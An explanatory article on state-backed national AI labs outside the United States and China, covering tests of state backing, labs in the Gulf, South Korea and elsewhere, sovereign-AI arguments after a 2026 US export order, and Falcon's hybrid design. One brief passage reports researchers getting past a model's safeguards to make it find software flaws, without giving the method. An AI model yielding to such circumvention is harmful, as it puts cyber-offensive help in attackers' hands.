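# State-backed national champion AI labs outside the United States and China

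## What makes an AI lab state-backed

A state-backed AI lab is a developer of large AI models that a government owns, controls, substantially funds, or selects and directs. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan and India all have such labs, and Canada, Russia and several European countries have developers that meet one of these criteria or come close. Many of them are also called "national champions", an older industrial policy term for a firm or institute that a government selects and supports so that the country has a strong competitor in an industry. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and the other governments mostly say they do not want to depend on either.

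### Models, weights and the cost of training

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, mostly text and computer code and often pictures, that people can adapt to many tasks. Training from scratch starts with random numbers. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of fragments. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable chips without asking the developer.

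Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, without releasing everything needed to rebuild them. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi put the weights of its Falcon-H1 model online in May 2025, but the OSAI Index, a Dutch-funded catalogue of how open such models are, found no training code, only a small sample of the main training data, and a licence that it does not count as open. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, a model from two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre, comes with its data, code and methods as well as its weights. A foreign government could run either model, but it could rebuild only Apertus, and only if it had the chips.

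Training requires AI chips (specialized processors, mostly from the American firm Nvidia), electricity, data and scarce specialists. Chips take the largest share of the public money, at least in South Korea. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that Seoul has earmarked 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, for a model near the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at a given time. About five-sixths of that, 3.9 trillion won, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the other 800 billion won is for training data. Participating companies must match the government's money with private funds, and presumably pay for salaries and electricity.

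The phrase "sovereign AI" appears in nearly all of these programmes. It means AI that a country can use, run or build without another country's permission. A country may well be able to run a model, which takes weights and chips, but not build one, which takes everything described in the paragraph above.

### Four tests of state backing

A lab can be called state-backed because a government owns it, pays for its work, sets its aims, or has the right to use its models first. These ties need not go together.

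A lab meets the ownership test if a government, a sovereign fund or a ruling family holds a majority of it or can otherwise decide who runs it. It meets the money test if its main model would not exist, or would be much smaller, without public funds or publicly supplied chips. It meets the aims test if a public body decides what the lab should build or sets the criteria the lab must meet to keep its support. It meets the first-use test if the state gets the models before other customers, or on terms unavailable to them.

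A lab is state-backed if the answer on ownership, money or aims is a clear yes. First use alone is not enough, because a ministry that pays for early access to a private company's model is only a customer. First use is still worth checking because it shows whether a government gets anything special for its money.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is the clearest example. It describes itself as part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). The council says it "sets the emirate's advanced technology priorities", and its board is chaired by the emirate's crown prince, Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, according to an Abu Dhabi Media Office headline. The same government owns the institute, funds it and sets its aims. The Department of Government Enablement announced that Abu Dhabi's public services platform, TAMM, had adopted the institute's Falcon models,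 but the public could also download the weights of models in that family. The institute is the most thoroughly governmental lab in the field, yet it does not meet the criterion of first use, at least for the models it publishes.

South Korea's labs have nearly the opposite profile. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage are private, and the state has no controlling stake in any of them. But they compete for public chips in a contest whose rules the Ministry of Science and ICT wrote, so a lab that wants to stay in has to build what the ministry rewards. In August 2026 the ministry dropped a fourth team, Motif Technologies, although by its own account Motif's model scored higher than any other from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many ability tests. Lee (2026) explains in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive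 next cut* that benchmarks counted for 40 points in 100 and expert and user assessments for the other 60, and that the ministry judged Motif weaker on usability.

### Four forms

Most state-backed labs take one of four forms, which differ mainly in how far the government stands from the people who train the model.

The government research institute is the arrangement closest to the state. The Technology Innovation Institute dates from 2020. According to ATRC, the UAE set up the council above it in the same year. The institute has no outside shareholders and can give its models away. LabIndex's *TII* lists Falcon-H1R, a small model for step-by-step reasoning from January 2026, as the newest, though this catalogue entry is unsigned and so a weak source.

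In the second form, a ruling family or sovereign fund controls a company. G42, also in Abu Dhabi, is a technology group with private shareholders, and its board is the best guide to who controls it. The Abu Dhabi Media Office reports that the chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the emirate's deputy ruler. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi assesses plans for sovereign funds in turbulent year*. The board also includes Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the state fund Mubadala, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which holds a minority stake. Gulf News reports that Mubadala became a shareholder in a deal that brought two of its data-centre and IT businesses into G42.

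Saudi Arabia's national champion, Humain, has a simpler ownership structure. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain in May 2025 and later transferred to it an older AI company that PIF wholly owned, as Zawya reported. That October, PIF and Aramco (2025) agreed that Aramco, the state oil company, would take a "significant minority stake" while PIF kept the majority. Aramco's stake changes little on the ownership test, since the Saudi state controls Aramco too. Humain's chatbot runs on a model named ALLAM 34B, according to Arabian Business.

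In a state competition, the labs stay privately owned and a ministry is both sponsor and judge. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that South Korea's competition began in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry is providing each of the three remaining teams with about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from around 768 per team in the first half.

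The loosest form of state backing is subsidised computing. Since 2024, Japan's economy ministry has paid part of the computing bill of developers such as Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company then a decade old, through a programme called GENIAC. The IndiaAI Mission, a central government programme, gives selected developers the use of chips at public expense, including the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI and BharatGen, an academic consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. In both programmes, developers propose what to build and the state decides whether to help. Whether such a developer counts as state-backed depends mainly on the money test, and the hard part is deciding how much help is material.

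### Borderline cases

France's Mistral is the company most often called a European champion, and President Macron has held it up as a standard-bearer of French innovation (FrenchWeb, *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA*, 2026). Public investors own some of it. The French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg took part in its €3 billion round in September 2026, which Samsung led (Tech.eu, *Mistral secures €3B Series D*, 2026). A year earlier, the largest shareholder was the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML with 11 percent (École Polytechnique, 2025), so Bpifrance cannot have held more than that at the time. No government controls Mistral or tells it what to train, and private investors would probably have provided the money if the public ones had stayed away.

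Canada's Cohere was an equally easy case until 29 October 2026, when Ottawa committed up to C$1.6 billion, to be paid in stages, for a stake in the company. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out the conditions: at least 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, and a headquarters that stays Canadian. Cohere can still open the second headquarters it plans in Berlin after its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha, a deal whose terms Soltys (2026) described in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, puts the company's value at $36 billion, so Ottawa would hold less than 5 percent. But Potter (2026), in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*,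 reported that the funding round could reach $7 billion, and if that figure is in Canadian dollars, the government is supplying nearly a quarter of the new money.

Switzerland's Apertus model has no company behind it. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two federal institutes of technology, built it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, so the public owns the institutions and pays most of the cost. But academics set the aims, and because everything about the model is open, nobody gets access to it before anyone else.

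The Russian state holds 50 percent plus one share of Sber, the country's largest bank, but Sber's profits are large enough to pay for its AI models without a subsidy. Sber presented its latest model, GigaChat 4, on 26 November 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). Outside experts put the cost of developing the new model at 4 to 6 billion roubles, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026).

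### Where the line falls

On these tests, Sber is state-backed through ownership alone, and Apertus through public institutions and public money. Mistral is not state-backed. Cohere is the hardest to classify. It fails the ownership test, and it fails the aims test because none of the Canadian government's published conditions specifies what kind of model it must train. It probably passes the money test because, according to the government's announcement, the investment lets Cohere build "far more advanced models". Someone who doubts that claim and thinks private investors would have provided the money instead can reasonably leave Cohere out.

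State backing is hard to identify partly because public money often comes through intermediaries. Bpifrance invests as a bank would, and the Canadian government calls its stake in Cohere a commercial investment. In Abu Dhabi, the difficulty is that the same man chairs G42 and advises the state on national security, so it is hard to tell in which role he makes a given decision.

The answers also change, sometimes within months. South Korea plans to invest its 4.7 trillion won in the frontier project as equity, possibly through a special purpose company, so that the public can share in the returns. The ministry, which has so far funded and evaluated participants, would then also become an owner. Humain may move partly in the other direction. According to Arabian Business, its chief executive wants to list the shares in Riyadh and on Nasdaq within four years, which would bring private shareholders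 into a company that the Saudi state now controls. The list below therefore describes the labs as of late 2026. It gives the founding year of the whole organisation, and SK Telecom and Sber were founded long before they built any language model.

| Lab | Country | Form | Founded | Recent main model | Principal funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Government institute | 2020 | Falcon-H1 family | Abu Dhabi government |
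| G42 | UAE | Ruler-controlled company | 2018 | Jais 2 | Abu Dhabi investors, including Mubadala; Microsoft |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Sovereign fund's company | 2025 | ALLAM 34B | Public Investment Fund |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | State competition | 2020 | K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG group; state-supplied chips |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | State competition | 1984 | A.X K2 | Own revenue; state-supplied chips |
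| Upstage | South Korea | State competition | 2020 | Solar Open2 | Private investors; state-supplied chips |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | Subsidised computing | 2014 | PLaMo family | Private shareholders; GENIAC subsidy |
| Sarvam AI | India | Subsidised computing | 2023 | Sarvam-105B | Private investors; IndiaAI Mission chips |
| Cohere | Canada | Borderline, narrowly inside | 2019 | Command family | Private investors; federal stake of up to C$1.6 billion |
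| Swiss AI Initiative | Switzerland | Borderline, inside | 2023 | Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public research institutions |
| Sber | Russia | Borderline, inside | 1841 | GigaChat 4 | Own profits; the state is majority owner |
| Mistral | France | Borderline, outside | 2023 | Mistral Large 4 | Private investors |

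## Why governments pay for models of their own

Governments that pay for AI models usually give sovereignty as the reason. Pablo Chavez, who writes on technology policy, counted nearly 130 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in more than 50 countries, up from roughly 40 in 30 countries two years earlier, according to Continental Currents' *What Does Sovereignty Mean, Anyway?*. "Sovereign AI" has at least four meanings, and a government can spend heavily on one kind of sovereignty while gaining little of the others.

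### Four meanings of sovereign AI

Assured access means nobody abroad can cut a country off from the models it uses. Control means the country decides where a model runs, what people may do with it and who sees the data that passes through it. The ability to build means having the staff, chips and data to train a model from scratch. Local fit means a model works well in the country's languages and suits its laws and customs.

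OpenAI's work for the Abu Dhabi government provides some control without assured access. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's models help officials check food import applications against the emirate's rules, and that they run on chips in data centres inside the UAE. The data can stay in the country, but the models still belong to an American company. A ministry that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers has both access and control, though it may employ nobody who could train a successor. South Korean labs can train large models, but they use Nvidia's chips and so depend on American export policy. A Korean who pays for ChatGPT gets a model that works well in Korean, but not assured access, control or the ability to train a replacement.

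Academic definitions mostly divide sovereign AI into components. *Sovereign AI* (2025) lists data, compute, models and norms. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses the same four and adds that sovereignty in each ranges from full domestic control to a managed dependence on foreign providers. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) objects that a list of national assets doesn't show what a country can do with them. For example, a government can't use a data centre without people to run it.

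Officials define AI sovereignty in the way that suits their position. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told governments at a summit in India in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI at once by adopting American technology while their national champions developed their own, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. His definition requires control but not the ability to build, and it comes from a government that wants to export AI. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act also concerns control, setting four tiers of sovereignty for cloud services, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. South Korea's science ministry wants the ability to build, and counts a model as independent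 only if the developer controls the design, training and weights, according to 윤 (2026), in *전 국민 무료 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree.

### The main argument

Most of the public case for a domestic model is about assured access, and it needs four premises:

1. A foreign government or company can cut off or restrict access to its models.
2. Losing that access would do serious harm.
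3. A domestic model would be good enough to take over.
4. No cheaper route gives the same protection.

If any one of them fails, so does the argument as a case for assured access, although a government might still want a domestic model for its language, industry or army.

### Can others cut off access?

Before 2026 this premise was mostly speculation. Then two episodes within three months gave it some evidence.

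In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it off general sale. Roughly 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text). According to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), JPMorgan had access and four other large American banks reportedly did too, but senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters they knew of no European bank that did.

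Requests from abroad followed at once. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian payment companies were pressing Anthropic for access. British banks were promised access within a week, and The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* later reported that Japan's three largest banks would become the first Japanese members. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The April restriction was a private company's decision about a dangerous product. It also shut out nearly every company in the United States, and it loosened over the following weeks.

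On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same base. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

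The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had reason to play the matter down, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the claim.

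For foreign governments, the legal tool matters more than the dispute. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time anyone has enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. He also doubts that the law covers this kind of access. When a customer in Paris queries a model over the internet, the weights stay on the American server, and it is unclear whether anything has been exported. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

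Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to receive Mythos 5 but kept its block on Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. All the organisations on the list were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

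### What foreign users lost

Ordinary customers abroad lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable, and it came back in less than three weeks. Americans could not use it in the meantime either. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and foreign members of Project Glasswing presumably kept Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order affected only the two new models.

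Cyber defenders lost more time. In early June Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA could not start testing Mythos 5 until September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait partly to the export order and partly to months of wrangling over terms. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, received it. Anthropic itself declined to submit the model to the British institute, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

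European politicians reacted as if they had lost much more. According to The Edge Singapore, Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, said the "AI war has already begun", and Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy.

A sceptic can point out that ENISA had another supplier. OpenAI had already given it GPT-5.6-Cyber and later gave it GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The United States also has a strong commercial reason to keep selling. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Rozenshtein expected the government to settle quickly for much the same reason,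 and it did so within three weeks.

A second American supplier protects a foreign government only against the first supplier's decisions. Both companies answer to the US government, and on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at that government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The think tank consistently criticizes the administration, but OpenAI gave the same account of the request. The rules that now apply are secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October, says it is not known whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

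The premise therefore holds, but more narrowly than the politicians claimed. Washington can cut off foreigners overnight and has done so once, briefly. Longer-lasting restrictions have applied only to the newest and most dangerous models.

### Would the loss do serious harm?

A cut-off can stop work that depends on a model, and it can leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers have. The June order is weak evidence of the first harm, because moving several products to another model is inconvenient and expensive for a company but not a national emergency. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients that switching to another model, such as Opus 4.8, might keep their work going, though they would first have to check the new model against their contracts, data rules and sector regulations.

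The security harm could be much larger. Anthropic says the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months, and that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. It also expects many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and says some may release them without safeguards. These are a seller's estimates of its own product, but if they are even roughly right, a hospital or power company that gets such a tool six months after its attackers has a real problem. Just Security makes the same point about schools, hospitals and utilities outside the restricted programmes, and notes that many of them are American.

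Europe's power grids kept running during the three months that ENISA waited, so that delay was survivable, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen once governments have built AI into everyday administration. In Abu Dhabi, officials still make the final decision on each application, so they could presumably go back to reading them unaided. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, has signed for five years to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE, and a sudden loss after those five years would do much more harm than one today. Nobody has yet lost access to all American models at once, which would do the most damage but which Washington also has the most reason to avoid.

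### Would a domestic model be good enough?

In June, foreign users lost access to one company's two newest models but kept its less capable ones, including Opus 4.8. A domestic model weaker than Opus 4.8 would not have replaced what they lost. To make up for a restriction like this, a country would need a frontier model, and no state-backed lab has one.

South Korea's government has more or less conceded this. After Mythos appeared, the ministry acknowledged that the landscape had changed since it set the competition's 95 percent target. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon cited cybersecurity threats as one reason for adding the frontier programme. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who are doubtful. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model, if one emerges, to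 the existing national ones. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the original project was also meant to reach the frontier of its day, and that the frontier will have moved again by next year.

Supporters can reasonably answer the charge that domestic models are mediocre by saying that a backup need not be as good as what it replaces. A model that drafts letters, summarises case files and answers questions about pensions would keep much of a government running if every American service disappeared. Training one also leaves a country with people who know how to train the next. But the country is then buying protection against a total cut-off, which is less likely than a restriction on the most capable models. Open-weight models, which anyone can already download, are a cheap alternative for that purpose.

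### Cheaper routes

Building these models is expensive. South Korea's existing competition is a 530 billion won project, according to 윤, and the planned frontier programme would cost the state almost nine times as much.

Adapting an open-weight model avoids nearly all the cost of the original training. A government downloads the weights, trains the model further on local text or official documents and runs it on its own servers. Nobody can take the weights back. Lee Seong-yeob objects that a developer may change its terms or start charging, which would leave the country with no real sovereignty. This is a serious risk with future models, but a much smaller one with a model the country already holds under a permissive licence. The country can keep using that model while it looks for another supplier, though the model will slowly fall behind newer ones. A domestic model protects better against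 a cut-off only if it beats the best open-weight model available, or if the government expects developers to stop releasing new ones.

Renting gives governments the best models for the least money. The $3.5 billion that South Korea has earmarked for its frontier programme would buy 28 trillion output tokens even at the price of Mythos Preview, or more than 500,000 for every South Korean. OpenAI also offers governments national arrangements, which Chatham House says include data centres in the UAE and Norway. Running the models locally helps protect data but does little to guarantee access. It may even make it legally easier to cut off access, because Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls, and a model that runs in an Emirati data centre must have its weights there.

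Pooling resources would spread the cost of building models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed earlier in 2026 that Britain, Canada and European countries share computing resources with South Korea and Japan. After the June order, he said that over-reliance on certain models leaves countries vulnerable. Chatham House also favours cooperation among such middle powers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent. That leaves about a tenth for all other countries, so even a coalition of all of them would have less than China. Its members would also have to agree on where the chips go and whose companies get to use the model first. Each member would still depend on its partners, though that is presumably better than depending on Washington alone.

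**Specialising in applications** means using others' models to build good tools for hospitals, courts or farms. Shrivastava argues in *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* that for some countries this brings more public value than building models. It protects against losing access to a model only if the tools can switch to another, which the buyer has to insist on from the start.

| Route | Main public cost | What remains after a total American cut-off | Main weakness |
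|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 4.7 trillion won for South Korea's frontier programme | The domestic model | Likely to trail the frontier; needs imported chips |
| Adapting open weights | Chips and staff to adapt and run the model | The downloaded model | Others decide whether there is a next one |
| Renting | Usage fees | Nothing, or whatever Washington permits | Offers no assured access |
| Pooling | A share of a joint programme | The joint model | Partners must agree on sites, money and access |
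| Specialising | Software development | Tools that work with other models | Depends on someone else's model |

Most independent policy institutes recommend a mix of the cheaper routes. Brookings (2026) calls its version "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, finds several suppliers and insists on common standards so that it can switch between them. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, James Landay likewise advises governments to keep their options open without losing access to the most capable models. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism would be a mistake* (2026) warns most countries against isolating themselves in the name of sovereignty.

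These institutes do not necessarily think access is safe. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the British tester's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Accepting the first premise but rejecting the fourth is, on present evidence, the stronger position for most countries, because a stock of open-weight models and contracts with several suppliers would cover much of the same risk. South Korea and Japan, with their large technology industries, have the best case for an exception.

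### Language

Ministries often say that foreign models serve their countries' languages and cultures badly. South Korea plans a free national chatbot, "AI for Everyone", that would specialise in Korean language and culture and include a version for older people. Saudi Arabia launched Humain partly to build Arabic models.

The Korean case is weaker than it sounds. 윤 cites figures from the app analyst Sensor Tower that put South Korea second only to the United States in spending on the ChatGPT app, with about $200 million of the $3.5 billion the app has earned worldwide. Revenue per download is $8.70, almost the same as in the United States. People do not spend that much on a product that handles their language poorly. The argument is stronger for languages with few written texts and few paying customers, which an American company has little commercial reason to serve well. Even for those languages,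 a government may get most of what it wants by collecting good text and adapting an open-weight model with it.

### Industry

The industrial argument is that a country with its own model developers will keep skilled people, spread AI through its other industries and send less money abroad. Bae told South Korea's parliament that the national project was meant to expand the use of AI in industry and the public sector. The Canadian government attached conditions on jobs and headquarters to its stake in Cohere.

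Savings on subscription fees cannot cover the programme's cost. South Koreans' total spending on the ChatGPT app so far equals about a seventeenth of the $3.5 billion frontier budget. That total excludes business spending and will grow, but the case for the programme still has to rest on wider benefits, which are much harder to measure. Choi has a more immediate concern that two national programmes may both pay for the same datasets.

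Some economists question the aim itself. In *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026), García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, and Dutta criticise the habit of treating a country as sovereign only to the extent that it can produce the whole chain of AI technology. By that standard, the United States qualifies, China qualifies to a lesser extent and every other country fails. They propose coordinated specialisation, in which countries divide the work.

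Chip vendors are the most vocal supporters of national models, and they have the most obvious financial interest in them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. Nvidia would sell most of the equipment, as South Korea's frontier budget shows. Huang may still be right, but a finance ministry should give his advice less weight because Nvidia would profit from it.

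### Defence

Armed forces have a stronger reason than most to want a model that no outsider can switch off or restrict, and they want to use it for things a foreign company may forbid. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is limited to defensive work, while Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. An allied intelligence service that wanted the same help would need permission from both the company and Washington.

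Even the US government dislikes limits on how it uses AI companies' technology. In June it instructed its agencies to end contracts with companies that impose them. A smaller country has less bargaining power and often no domestic supplier. It could run an open-weight model on an isolated military network, which would probably be good enough for translation, logistics or document analysis. Both an open-weight model and a domestic model that trails the frontier would do less well in cyber operations, where having the most capable model matters most.

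## State-owned and ruler-controlled labs in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia direct their AI labs mainly by owning them. An owner appoints the board and the chief executive, approves the budget, and can move people, chips or whole companies from one organization to another. With firms it doesn't own, a government has to use competition rules or grant contracts instead. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), for example, moved its older AI firm, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into Humain within months of Humain's launch (Wamda, 2025).

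Control by a ruling family allows quick decisions but leaves few written records. The family can change a lab's aims at a board meeting, whereas South Korea's ministry has to explain how it scores its contestants. Most public information about the Gulf labs comes from the labs themselves, their business partners and newspapers close to the same governments, so it is better evidence of ownership than of model quality.

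### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute is the research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The council's secretary-general, Faisal al Bannai, also advises the UAE's president, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026). Amazon (2025), announcing a partnership with the institute, listed ten research centres in fields such as cryptography, directed energy, propulsion and biotechnology, with one centre covering both AI and digital science. The council can fund AI models that earn nothing for as long as it wants, but it can just as easily move the money to another field, such as propulsion.

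Falcon nevertheless has customers. Amazon offers the models through its cloud service, and AI71, a company the council set up to sell products based on its research, lists tools for businesses and governments on Amazon's online marketplace. Amazon also says that the Abu Dhabi government institute trained Falcon, its best-known series of models, on the American company's infrastructure.

### From very large models to small ones

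The institute's first widely used model, Falcon 40B, came out in the spring of 2023. The name refers to its 40 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Falcon 180B followed in September and was then among the largest models anyone could download. Later Falcon models have been much smaller. Falcon 2, released in 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the Falcon-H1 family, released in May 2025, ranges from half a billion to 34 billion. In January 2026 the institute released its reasoning model, Falcon H1R 7B, and Falcon-H1 Arabic, which comes in sizes of 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters.

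The institute used about as much computing to train the largest Falcon-H1 as it had for Falcon 180B, but the newer model was smaller and was trained on far more text. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest Falcon-H1, trained on about 18 trillion tokens according to the institute's technical report, took about 3.7 × 10²⁴.

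Hugging Face, the website that hosts the weights, said training Falcon 180B took about 7 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour cost between $2 and $4, the run cost $14 million to $28 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

Small models are cheaper to run. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 34-billion-parameter model needs less than a fifth of the computation of Falcon 180B. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single chip, while Falcon 180B takes up 360 gigabytes and needs several. A hospital or ministry that wants a model on its own servers will usually prefer the small one. By focusing on small models, the institute has stopped competing to build the most capable one, though Aletihad still describes its work as leadership in "frontier AI".

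The latest releases are more specialised still. In October 2026 the institute published Falcon-Emirati, which has 7 billion parameters according to Aletihad's Arabic edition. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents the model as having learned the local dialect and culture. A day later, *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) announced a speech recognition system. Few people speak Emirati Arabic and fewer write it down, so this is probably the best use of a small public lab.

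### How the hybrid design works

Recent Falcon models are fast partly because they combine two ways of using earlier text, attention and a state-space layer.

Most language models rely on attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with each earlier token's key and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. This lets the model retrieve an exact name from fifty pages earlier. But a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, so a text a hundred times longer takes ten thousand times as many. The computer also has to keep all the keys and values in memory.

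A state-space layer keeps a summary of fixed size instead. If *x*ₜ is the list of numbers for token *t* and *h*ₜ is the summary after that token, the layer computes:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

*A*ₜ sets how much of the old summary is kept, *B*ₜ sets how much of the new token is added, and *C*ₜ sets what the layer takes from the summary to produce the output, *y*ₜ. In Mamba, the type of state-space layer the institute uses, all three depend on the current token, so the layer can drop most of the summary when the subject changes and keep it mid-sentence. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. However, the summary loses detail, so a telephone number from page two may be gone by page fifty.

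Falcon-H1 uses both in every block of the network:

1. The block sends the same input to an attention part and a Mamba part, which run side by side.
2. The attention part looks up exact details in the earlier tokens, while the Mamba part updates its running summary.
3. The block joins the two outputs and mixes them with another set of learned weights.
4. It adds the result to its original input, runs each token through an ordinary feed-forward network and passes everything to the next block.

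Because the Mamba part does much of the processing, the model can use less attention and store fewer keys and values. The memory and computation it needs still grow with the length of the text, but more slowly. The institute says that Falcon H1R produces up to 1,500 tokens a second on one chip when handling 64 requests at once, nearly twice as many as Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba.

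### The Falcon licence

The institute has changed its licence terms several times. It first released Falcon 40B with a royalty on larger commercial revenues, then dropped the royalty within weeks and adopted Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence for Falcon 180B required companies to get separate permission to offer the model as a hosted service. Since 2024 the institute has used its own licence, based on Apache 2.0 with an added acceptable use policy.

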